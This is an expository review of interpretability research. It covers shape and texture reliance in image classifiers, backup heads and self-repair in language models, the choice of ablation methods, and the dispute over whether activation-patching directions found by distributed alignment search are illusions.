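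The results also depend on the photographs and categories used. The researchers chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and the network only had to name one of 16 broad categories. When they repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the average category kept 24% of its accuracy with local shape suppressed and 62% with texture suppressed, down from 79.5% in the table. Telling dog breeds apart probably takes more surface detail than telling a dog from a boat. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories. Shuffling reduced accuracy unusually little for corn, guacamole, zebras and stone walls, which consist largely of repeated patterns.

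Suppressing one cue at a time can miss a cue that has a backup, as the hand-made rules showed. Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed cues in pairs, in networks trained on ImageNet and then further trained on other collections of photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to chance when only colour remained. This is better evidence that shape matters than the results of suppressing single cues, although the "only shape" pictures still contained any texture the filter had not removed.

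The ranking changed with the subject matter. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. As with the repainted ImageNet, the training data strongly influenced which cue the network used.

Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "texture". Geirhos and colleagues use the word for any pattern whose statistics are the same across a region, so a crowd of bottles counts as texture. Burgert and colleagues use it for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and treat the form of each bottle as local shape. A network that recognises bottles by their necks would look texture-biased in the conflict test and reliant on local shape in the suppression test. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the conflict test may have been measuring reliance on local shape.

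Kim and colleagues also criticise the suppression tests. They write that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for low-level texture, which is a fair criticism because the filter leaves much of it in the image. Their objection to a dependence on ratios seems misplaced, because the suppression results give a separate figure for each cue, so readers can still see when a network uses both badly.

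### Equal damage to shape and texture

A fall in accuracy depends on how much the network relies on a cue and on how much useful information the treatment destroyed. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to hold the information loss constant. They used an 800-photograph benchmark built in the same way, with Gaussian blur to suppress texture and grid distortion to suppress shape. Grid distortion bends a picture smoothly, like a print on unevenly stretched rubber, so it makes no false edges.

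To put the two treatments on one scale, they measured how well the 16 categories could still be told apart. They described each photograph by a fixed set of statistics about its patterns at different scales and positions, without using a trained network. They then found the combinations of these statistics that best separate the categories in the undamaged photographs. In that space, separability J is the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them, and the damage done by a treatment is

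damage = 1 − J(treated) / J(original).

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. The researchers applied each treatment at many strengths and compared the networks' accuracy where the two treatments did similar damage.

Jiang and colleagues tested five CNNs with blur and distortion matched for damage, and all five kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. They conclude that these CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, at least for these two treatments, and contrast this with the opposite conclusion from unmatched treatments.

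The matching may not be what reversed the result, however. Before matching, they had tested each treatment at a single representative strength, with these results:

| Network | Accuracy kept under blur | Accuracy kept under distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

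Before matching, four of the five networks lost more from blur, so most of the reversal appeared when the treatments changed. Matching changed the order only for EfficientNet. Measuring the effect of matching would require applying it to the shuffling and the bilateral filter as well.

Both replacements favour the new conclusion. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, Gaussian blur leaves 66% of the shape, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may be due to lost shape. Grid distortion can leave small parts intact. A cat's ear, for example, may bend but stay joined to the head. Grid distortion may therefore be closer to the 3 × 3 shuffle, under which the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy, than to the 6 × 6 shuffle.

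Jiang and colleagues report that distortion reduced one shape statistic to 22% of its original value and the other to 1.5%. But they also show that moving a photograph five pixels sideways greatly reduces the same statistics without changing the object. The distortion may therefore have lowered the statistics mostly by moving the outlines.

The damage scale has a weakness too, because the researchers fitted it to the 800 original photographs and then measured J on those same photographs. With up to 512 dimensions and so few examples, the fit can separate the categories partly through chance details of individual photographs. Any alteration would disturb those details, so some of the measured damage may not be a loss of information about the categories, and that part could differ between blur and distortion. Three other measures of separability gave broadly similar trends, but they don't settle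 the matter if they share the same fitted space. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusions to the treatments, networks, photographs and statistics they used.

### Which disagreements remain

Some of these findings only appear to conflict. A ResNet-50 can follow texture on four out of five images whose shape and texture indicate different classes, and still lose most of its accuracy when its local shape cues are broken up. A network that adds up evidence from both cues could easily produce both results, because they describe different situations. Similarly, a probe can find shape information in the activations of a network that classifies by texture. The apparent conflict goes away once researchers state which of these they are measuring.

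Flaws in the images account for some of the disagreement about the size of the bias. Impure textures, painted backgrounds and unrecognisable objects make it unwise to treat 22.1% as a property of ResNet-50. These flaws matter less when comparing classifiers tested on the same images. The ResNet-50 trained on paintings and the one trained on photographs classified the same images, so the flaws alone can't explain why they scored 81% and 22%. Such comparisons still require separate counts of shape and texture answers, because of cases like the network that learned rotation first.

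The disagreement between Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues is harder to resolve. Both measure how much accuracy a network loses on ordinary photographs when one cue is missing, but they rank the cues in opposite orders. Some of the difference comes from where they draw the line between texture and local shape, and some from their choice of treatments. Better treatments would help with both, but comparing the cues also requires a common unit for the damage each treatment does. Jiang and colleagues base theirs on image statistics. Matching the treatments by how much they harm human recognition instead might change the ranking again. Choosing a unit raises the same problem as choosing a replacement value, and it is not clear that any one unit is right for every purpose.

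Networks can be compared under a single treatment without such a unit. With an 8 × 8 grid, the false edges alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its accuracy and the ResNet-50 with modern training to 55%, so the two were about equally sensitive to the edges. Actual shuffling reduced the networks to 7% and 34% of their accuracy. The basic network therefore depends more on the arrangement that shuffling destroys, whether or not that arrangement is called local shape.

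## Backup components in language models

Backups complicate tests of language models as well as image classifiers, because switching off the components that normally produce an answer may leave the answer almost unchanged. The best-studied example is the task of completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good model completes with "Mary".

### Heads that copy a name

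In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes such sentences. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At each position in the text, an attention head weights every word so far and copies information mainly from the words with the largest weights. It adds the result to a running total of activations for that position. After the last layer, the model uses this total to score every word in its vocabulary, as BERT does.

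Because the heads' outputs add up, researchers can calculate a head's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the score of "Mary" if nothing else changes. Its total effect is the change in the score when researchers ablate the head and let the later layers respond.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The margin, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the other name, averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences. Three heads near the end of the network had large positive direct effects on the margin. They put most of their weight on "Mary" and raised the score of whichever name they put weight on, so the researchers called them name movers. Earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice and steer the name movers away from it. Two more heads, the negative name movers, lower the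 score of the name they put weight on, perhaps to keep the model from making confident mistakes.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads now had large direct effects on the answer, and the researchers called the top eight "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied "John". The researchers guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them.

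### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. The researchers gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (the answer is baseball). They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts and measured the change in the score of the model's top word.

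In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation also deprives later layers of information. When the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

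They also found a different kind of compensation. Besides attention heads, each layer has an MLP, a small neural network that processes one position at a time. Some late MLPs lower the score of the leading word. If an earlier layer that normally raises that score is missing, these MLPs lower it less, so the final score falls less than expected even though no other component has taken over the missing layer's job.

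In the middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost score. The more a layer had contributed directly, the more the later layers made up for its loss. The relation was tightest for layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance. But almost all of the compensation for layer 23 came from the MLPs, so the 92% is evidence of weaker opposition and provides little evidence about replacement heads.

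### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on general text instead of one narrow task. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score, ablating it changes its direct effect by about −0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

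Rushing and Nanda ablated the heads of several models on up to a million tokens, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. With the same head missing, the correct word's logit might fall by the head's full direct effect, stay the same or even rise. They rejected simple summaries such as "late heads are 70% repaired".

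A model can recover part of the score lost when a head is ablated without using any backup component. Before the final step, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size, an operation called LayerNorm. Ablating a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which magnifies all the remaining scores. Suppose the correct word's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks by 2%. The score falls by 0.5 and then rises by about 0.3, so more than half of the loss disappears.

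Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm accounts for around 30% of the self-repair, though elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of the head's direct effect. They advise treating the estimate as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise figure.

They also traced part of the reduced opposition from MLPs to small sets of neurons. If a head adds x to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by 0.3x and the self-repair is 0.7x. In the final MLP of one model, which has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that did this differed between prompts.

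### What to put in place of a head

These experiments used different replacement values, which ask different questions of the network.

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. This tests the effect of deleting the head, which is useful for making a model smaller. But later layers may depend on the head's usual output as a constant, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the information the head carries. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

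Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of texts. It tests whether the answer depends on what varies within that set. Every sentence in the original task repeats a name, so an average over them would still carry the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on another text, and researchers usually average the results over several texts. This tests what would happen if only that head had processed a different text. McGrath and colleagues consider it probably the most principled choice, because the model produces every inserted value on some real text. However, Rushing and Nanda point out that there may be no input that produces the resulting combination of activations.

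Ablation methods can disagree even in a tiny network. Suppose a head outputs +1 for half of all names and −1 for the rest, and a later component uses only the square of this number, which is always 1. Replacing the output with zero or with its average, which is also 0, changes the square to 0, so the head looks essential. Resampling replaces the output with the head's output for another name, which also squares to 1, so it has no effect. Both results are correct, because the later component needs the head to be active but does not use its information about the name.

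How much LayerNorm compensates also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, LayerNorm's divisor shrank in 91% of cases after resampling, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, where only LayerNorm could have compensated, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct word's score even though the head had been helping.

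### Counterweights already at work

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some components oppose others all the time and that an ablation removes this opposition, so self-repair does not require components that switch on after damage. Their argument extends the explanation for the late MLPs to heads that researchers had described as backups.

They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to say whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false twin that differed in one detail. One or two neurons in each model, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. They measured how far an ablation moves a core neuron on a scale they call the dose:

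dose = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the statement and its twin, and Δ is the twin's activation minus the statement's. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its twin's activation.

As an example, take a neuron with an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false twin:

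| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | +2 |
| Average of the pair (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Value from the true statement (3) | +1 | −1 |
| Value from the false statement (1) | −1 | +1 |

Here zero ablation more than reverses the neuron's signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, although it is supposed to remove the signal.

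Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other components contributed to the right answer at different doses. Between −1 and +1, they found an approximately straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose.

A counterweight is a component with a negative slope. If its baseline is 0 and its slope is −1, it lowers the right answer's margin by 1 in the intact model and contributes nothing at a dose of 0. Mean ablation of the core in the example would therefore show a self-repair of 1 from this component. Resampling would show 0 or 2, depending on which text supplied the value. The component follows the same rule in every case, and only the ablation makes it look unreliable. This might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed.

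Of the 81 components tested downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses were used to predict the contribution at two doses in between, and the predictions accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

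There is good evidence that much of the compensation is gradual and already present in the intact model, but that evidence covers a narrow range of cases. The main test used one kind of question, and the researchers selected components whose weights linked them to words such as "true" and "false". They concede that the doses they tested cannot rule out other smooth curves. A component with a negative slope may also still act as a backup. For example, a head that adds a little to the score of "Mary" in the intact model, and steadily more as the name movers' signal weakens, would be both a counterweight by this definition and a backup in the ordinary sense.

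*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both processes can occur in the same network. Its experiment ablated ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one after another, in Pythia-410M. The backup heads contributed more and more, while the heads that normally suppress copied words lost nearly all of their effect. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce this response in the backup heads, so they react to more than a missing direct signal.

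### Causes that single removals miss

Ablating a component and looking for a change is a counterfactual test, which counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Aaron Mueller uses two standard examples from philosophy to show how this test can mislead.

In one example of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and each rock is enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the counterfactual test neither rock was a cause. Similarly, two neurons in a network might each be enough to push a third to its maximum. Removing either one alone leaves the third at its maximum, so neither appears to matter.

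In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption and writes that a simple ablation would find the first cause but not the backup. That is true only if the backup compensates incompletely. If Billy's rock always breaks the bottle, removing Suzy's doesn't change the outcome, so ablation would miss the first cause too. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by measuring direct effects, which exclude other heads' responses.

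The other example shows that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive, meaning that it need not pass along a chain of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

A simplified network from McGrath and colleagues has the same structure. One component outputs x, a later one outputs −x, and the answer is their sum, which is always 0. Changing x changes −x, so the later component depends on the earlier one. Changing only the later component's output changes the sum, so the answer depends on the later component. But the answer does not depend on the earlier component, because the later one cancels any change to x.

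Researchers who map a network as a diagram of connected components may therefore include components like the boulder if they infer that everything at the start of a chain matters to the answer. They may also lose the steps that explain how an intermediate result arises if they keep only components whose removal changes the answer. Mueller examined a model that continues numbered lists. Earlier work had found an internal feature for "the next item" in this model, but not what produced it. Tracing that feature instead of the final answer revealed detectors for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. It also revealed features for citations, which seem to reflect the sample of text rather than the general ability to continue lists.

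Mueller concedes that clear cases of simultaneous overdetermination had not yet been found in large language models. When several components raise the score of the same word, each usually contributes part of the increase, so removing one has a measurable effect. Known backup components are a different problem, since they respond when another component is missing.

### Removing heads together

The obvious remedy is to ablate components in combination. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this on the task with Mary and John. On its sentences, ablating the three name movers reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, so ablating either group alone understates its importance.

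Testing every combination of heads is impossible in practice. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ groups of any size. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads as the circuit, or the part of the network that performs the task, and even these have about 67 million subsets.

Wang and colleagues wanted their circuit to be complete, meaning that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model would have similar effects. They could not test every subset of heads, so they tested a selection. The circuit and the model differed little when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, such as the name movers. But when they built subsets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The model must therefore have had other ways of getting the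 answer that the 26 heads did not include.

Gong and colleagues avoided testing every combination of heads by starting from a group already known to matter. They measured the effect of ablating each other head, first with the known group in place and then with it missing, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A head scores zero if ablating it has the same effect in both conditions, including no effect in either. The method needs only a few runs per head.

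They scored the ranking by the chance that it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 50%. Their method scored 94%, against 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they started from other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score was about 40%, so the method was not just finding heads that respond to any disturbance. They also proved that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, the same sensitivity to small changes and the same effect when ablated as a head with no role at all, so examining heads one at a time in the intact model cannot always tell the two apart.

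The method works less well beyond this familiar circuit. Gong and colleagues compared its rankings with a direct measure of repair in 12 other tests covering four kinds of mechanism. The rank correlation was positive in 11, but the average was only 0.12. The method also requires a known starting group, and there may not be one in a case like Suzy and Billy's.

Mueller recommends a check that takes less computation and needs no starting group: activating a component where it is inactive, as well as removing it where it is active. If two components are each sufficient to cause an effect, activating either one alone would produce it. However, this check would also pick out a component that never becomes active in practice.

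### Relying on a component that is idle

Changing the names in the sentence changes GPT-2 small's answer, so we know the model relies on them without settling which heads matter. Whether it relies on a particular component that carries the information is in doubt. An example would be a hypothetical backup head that never affects the answer on any normal input but would produce the right name if the name movers failed.

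One answer is that the model does not rely on the backup. If reliance is how much the output changes when a component is removed, on stated inputs, then the backup's score is zero. Joseph Halpern's work on actual causes, which McGrath and colleagues suggest as a framework, supports the same answer. Under one of Halpern's tests, a component is a cause if the effect would have disappeared without it while the other components kept the values they actually had. Removing the name movers while the backup is held idle destroys the answer, so they are the cause. Removing the idle backup changes nothing, though it may still be useful to have.

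The opposite answer is that the model's ability does depend on the backup, because the ability would be much more fragile without it. Deleting only the name movers would not remove the ability. The backup also matters for predicting how the model handles unfamiliar inputs, since an input that disrupts the usual heads could bring the backup into use. Similarly, a description of the hand-made rule that uses cue A when B is blank would include A, even though B was present in every training picture.

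The disagreement is partly about the claim's purpose. The idle head is irrelevant to explaining how the model produced this answer, but it may be essential to predicting what the model would do after damage or on new inputs.

The actual backup name movers were not idle in the intact model. Together they contributed 0.57 to the margin, and this rose to 1.68 when Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers. Holding the backups at their original outputs during this ablation reduced the margin by a further 0.57. About two-thirds of the original margin still remained, so these eight heads are not the only reason the model still favors the correct answer.

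Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. They suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that later heads don't do it if an earlier one already has. If so, "backup" describes a head's role in one kind of sentence, and the same head may be the main name mover in another.

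## Finding one variable inside a network

Ablating an attention head shows whether an answer depends on that head, but not which piece of information the head supplies. The output of a head or a layer is a long list of numbers that can carry several pieces of information at once, each spread over many numbers. Researchers therefore look for a single direction in the activations, like the one a linear probe reads, that stands for one variable in a simple algorithm. They test a candidate direction by copying the activations' component along it from one run into another and leaving the rest unchanged.

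Suppose the activations are h on the current input and h′ on another input, and v is a direction of length 1. The patched activations are

h + (v·h′ − v·h) v.

The product v·h is the position of h along v. The formula replaces that position with the one from the other input and leaves the part of h perpendicular to v unchanged.

We can use an algorithm to predict what the patch should do. Take the task of deciding whether two pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. For the letters A A B C the answer is "no", because only the first pair matches. One algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, then whether those two results agree. On D E F F, its first result is "no match". If we insert that result while the algorithm processes A A B C, neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "yes". So if v stands for the first result, copying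 v from D E F F should change the network's answer on A A B C from "no" to "yes".

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the patched network gives the answer that the algorithm gives after the corresponding change. If the score is 100% for every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for the interventions tested. Even a patch with no effect would score about 50% in the matching task, because half of the time the two inputs have the same first result and the answer should stay the same.

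The inert unit in the network that adds three numbers would fail this test, although a probe reads it perfectly. When nobody knows the right direction in advance, researchers can search for it with distributed alignment search. The method starts from an arbitrary direction, patches it on many pairs of inputs, and adjusts it step by step, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the patched answers agree with the algorithm's as often as possible.

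### A patch through an inert unit and a dormant one

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a three-unit network in which this test accepts a direction that seems to have nothing to do with the computation. The network copies its input x to its output. Its three middle units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. Unit 1 is inert, because it varies with the input but has a weight of zero. Unit 2 is dormant, because it is 0 for every input but would change the output if its value changed. Unit 3 carries x to the output.

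The table shows what happens when the current input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5.

| What the patch copies | Middle units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| An equal mix of units 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, v is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two inputs have positions 1/√2 and 5/√2 along v, so the patch adds 4/√2 times v, which increases units 1 and 2 by 2 each. The difference between the inputs' positions comes from unit 1, but the patch also changes unit 2, whose weight of 2 turns the increase into 4 at the output. Unit 3 keeps its old value of 1. The same thing happens for any two inputs, so patching the mix scores 100%, as patching unit 3 does, even though no input ever changes unit 2.

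### One direction and its whole layer

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. In the prompt "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the repeated name, John, is the second of the two names listed. Heads in layers 7 and 8 send the later name movers a signal that amounts to "avoid the second name". If the names are swapped to "John and Mary", the signal becomes "avoid the first name". The right answer to both prompts is "Mary", but copying the signal from the first prompt into the second should make the name movers avoid Mary and answer "John".

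They used distributed alignment search to look for this signal in the hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work on this task had found to play no significant part, and in the running total of activations after layer 8. They measured how much each patch reduced the margin of the right name over the wrong one, where 100% means an average margin of zero, and interchange accuracy, here the share of patches after which the model chose the wrong name.

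| Patch | Fall in the margin | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model give the right answer, but copying one direction within it nearly halved the margin. The structure resembles that of the three-unit network. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so changes in at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. The learned direction has a component of length about 0.65 in this inert space and one of about 0.75 outside it. The inert component distinguishes the two kinds of sentence much better than the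 other does, and removing it from the direction eliminates most of the effect of copying.

Overfitting alone does not explain the result, because the test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from those used in the search. The researchers found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The existence of such a direction is therefore weak evidence of what the layer has learned. Makelov and colleagues argue that nearly every MLP between two communicating components will contain one.

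The result was stronger for factual recall in GPT2-XL, a larger model. Patching one direction could make the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but patching the whole layer had a negligible effect. This may explain why methods that edit facts by changing a language model's weights work even on layers that do not seem to store the fact. Such an edit is nearly equivalent to a patch along one direction and can activate a dormant pathway in the same way.

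The direction in the running total fared better. Removing the part of it that the three name movers cannot read made little difference. It was also close to the direction that most affects where the name movers put their weight, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 means identical, and random directions score around 0.03). Everything that reaches the last word's position passes through the running total, so no signal from an earlier component can bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions at bottlenecks like this one and checking them by means other than their effect on the output.

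### Whether the mixed direction is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a successful patch reveals something about how a network's activations are arranged, and that nothing in the three-unit network makes unit 3 the real carrier of x.

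The arithmetic of the small network supports them. Its output is x − x + x, where the direction (1, 1, 0) contributes the first x, (1, −1, 0) contributes −x, and unit 3 contributes the last x. We can also describe the middle layer with three new axes, (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1). The second axis is inert, because 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The third is dormant, because every input gives it −x + x = 0. The first therefore contributes the whole output. Unit 3 is one-third of the sum of the other two axes, so in this description it is a mixture of an inert direction and a dormant one.

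Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles can be exchanged in this way, but reply that in a real model the exchange would mix the activations of an MLP with those of the running total, which are separate parts of the network with different functions. If those parts are the natural units of explanation, the MLP direction is spurious. They also consider whether the MLP carries the signal in two directions that cancel, which would explain why patching the whole layer does nothing. They think this is less likely, because strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare, and because the direction appears whatever the MLP's weights are. This judgement is reasonable but depends on a view about what networks tend to be like, and they admit that they have no definition of the true explanation.

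Wu and colleagues also argue that unit 3 itself fails the test for inert parts. Unit 3 splits into an inert part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along unit 3 raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the remainder raises it only to 1.8, a fifth of the effect.

That calculation leaves the remainder shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching the whole line that the remainder lies on, which means scaling the remainder back to length 1. The middle units are then 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 5, so unit 3 passes. Scaling removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that it would make the result worse. However, the mixture of units 1 and 2 also passes after scaling, and without scaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than unit 3 does. The test can't separate the two directions in this network because only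 one direction matters to the last step of a network with a single output. It can be informative for GPT-2's MLP, which outputs 768 numbers.

The reply's more general point still holds. Inputs can make activations vary along inert dimensions too, so a direction that really carries a variable may have a sizeable inert part. An inert part is therefore not enough reason to reject a direction.

Wu and colleagues' final objection is to the evidence from GPT-2. The interchange accuracy in the MLP was at most 4.2%, while the model itself gets 91.6% of the sentences right, so they read the experiment as a failure to find anything. For comparison, they report about 85% in a study of another language model, Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues prefer the margin because several components often contribute to one signal, and three components that each removed half of the margin would together change the answer.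 The two groups nearly agree that the MLP does not hold the variable on this task, but they disagree about whether interchange accuracy or the margin would have misled someone who didn't already know that. Wu and colleagues' objection has less force for factual recall, where the patches did change answers.

### How training inflates a patch

The direction in the running total, which both camps could accept, also had a larger effect than the whole running total (140.7% against 123.6%). The main result of *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) is that if you divide an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole, as long as the changes are small enough for the network to respond roughly in proportion. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite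 direction.

The three-unit network responds exactly in proportion, so the sum is exact there. With the same inputs of 1 and 5:

| Direction patched | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | +8 |
| (1, −2, 1) | −4 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0 |
| Whole layer | +4 |

Patching the first direction alone gives an output of 9, although neither input produces more than 5. The direction is a combination that leaves out whatever normally limits the output, not a better representation of x than unit 3.

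Part of a change in the activations can affect the output more than the whole change does. How much more depends on the angle θ between the whole change and the direction to which the output is most sensitive. For one pair of inputs, the single direction with the largest effect lies halfway between these two directions, and its effect is (1 + 1/cos θ)/2 times that of the whole change. This ratio is 1.5 at 60°, about 3.4 at 80°, and about 2.1 in the three-unit network.

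Distributed alignment search usually trains a direction to make the other input's answer as probable as possible. The training score keeps improving even when a patch moves the answer further than swapping the whole input would, so the search favors directions with the largest effect. In the last activations before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching the learned direction for a film review's sentiment moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole input. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to match the effect of swapping the whole input instead of maximizing the effect.

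They also re-examined CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the strength of their patches. Distributed alignment search has a median score two to three times that of copying the whole state, and they attribute its lead in the ranking to this excess. Within networks, learned directions often had an effect in places where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

This account fits the GPT-2 results. Makelov and colleagues trained their directions to change the margin as much as possible. When they instead used the direction the name movers are most sensitive to, without training it on patches, the margin fell by 111.5%, less than for the whole running total.

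A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that a direction carries a variable. But an inflated effect doesn't show that the direction is wrong, since the direction in the running total passed several independent checks. Judging a direction against the effect of copying the whole state also assumes that one side of the earlier dispute is right. If an MLP carried two signals that cancel, copying the whole layer would have no effect, and each signal would look like an artefact of training.

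### Many explanations of one tiny network

These disputes concern which direction carries a given variable. Which algorithm the network uses may also be an open question. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation, using networks small enough to test every candidate explanation.

In the main illustration, a network with two hidden layers of three units learned to compute XOR perfectly. XOR takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. With two inputs and one output, the network has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections, so a computer can check all 262,144 subsets of them.

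One way to explain a network is to find a circuit that reproduces its behaviour and then work out what the units in the circuit do. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that each computed XOR without error on their own. For any one circuit, they also found several ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were fully consistent with the activations.

The other way is to propose an algorithm and look for its variables in the network. More than one algorithm computes XOR. One checks whether both inputs are 1 and whether both are 0, and answers 1 if neither holds. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answers 1 if either holds. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms. Both had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy in the same network, and each fitted in several different places.

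It matters that the researchers matched variables to groups of whole units rather than to learned directions, because this is a much tighter restriction than distributed alignment search imposes. Finding one algorithm in several places is the least troubling result, since a network may hold more than one copy of a value. Finding two algorithms with perfect scores is harder to accept, because each implies a different account of what the network computes before reaching its answer.

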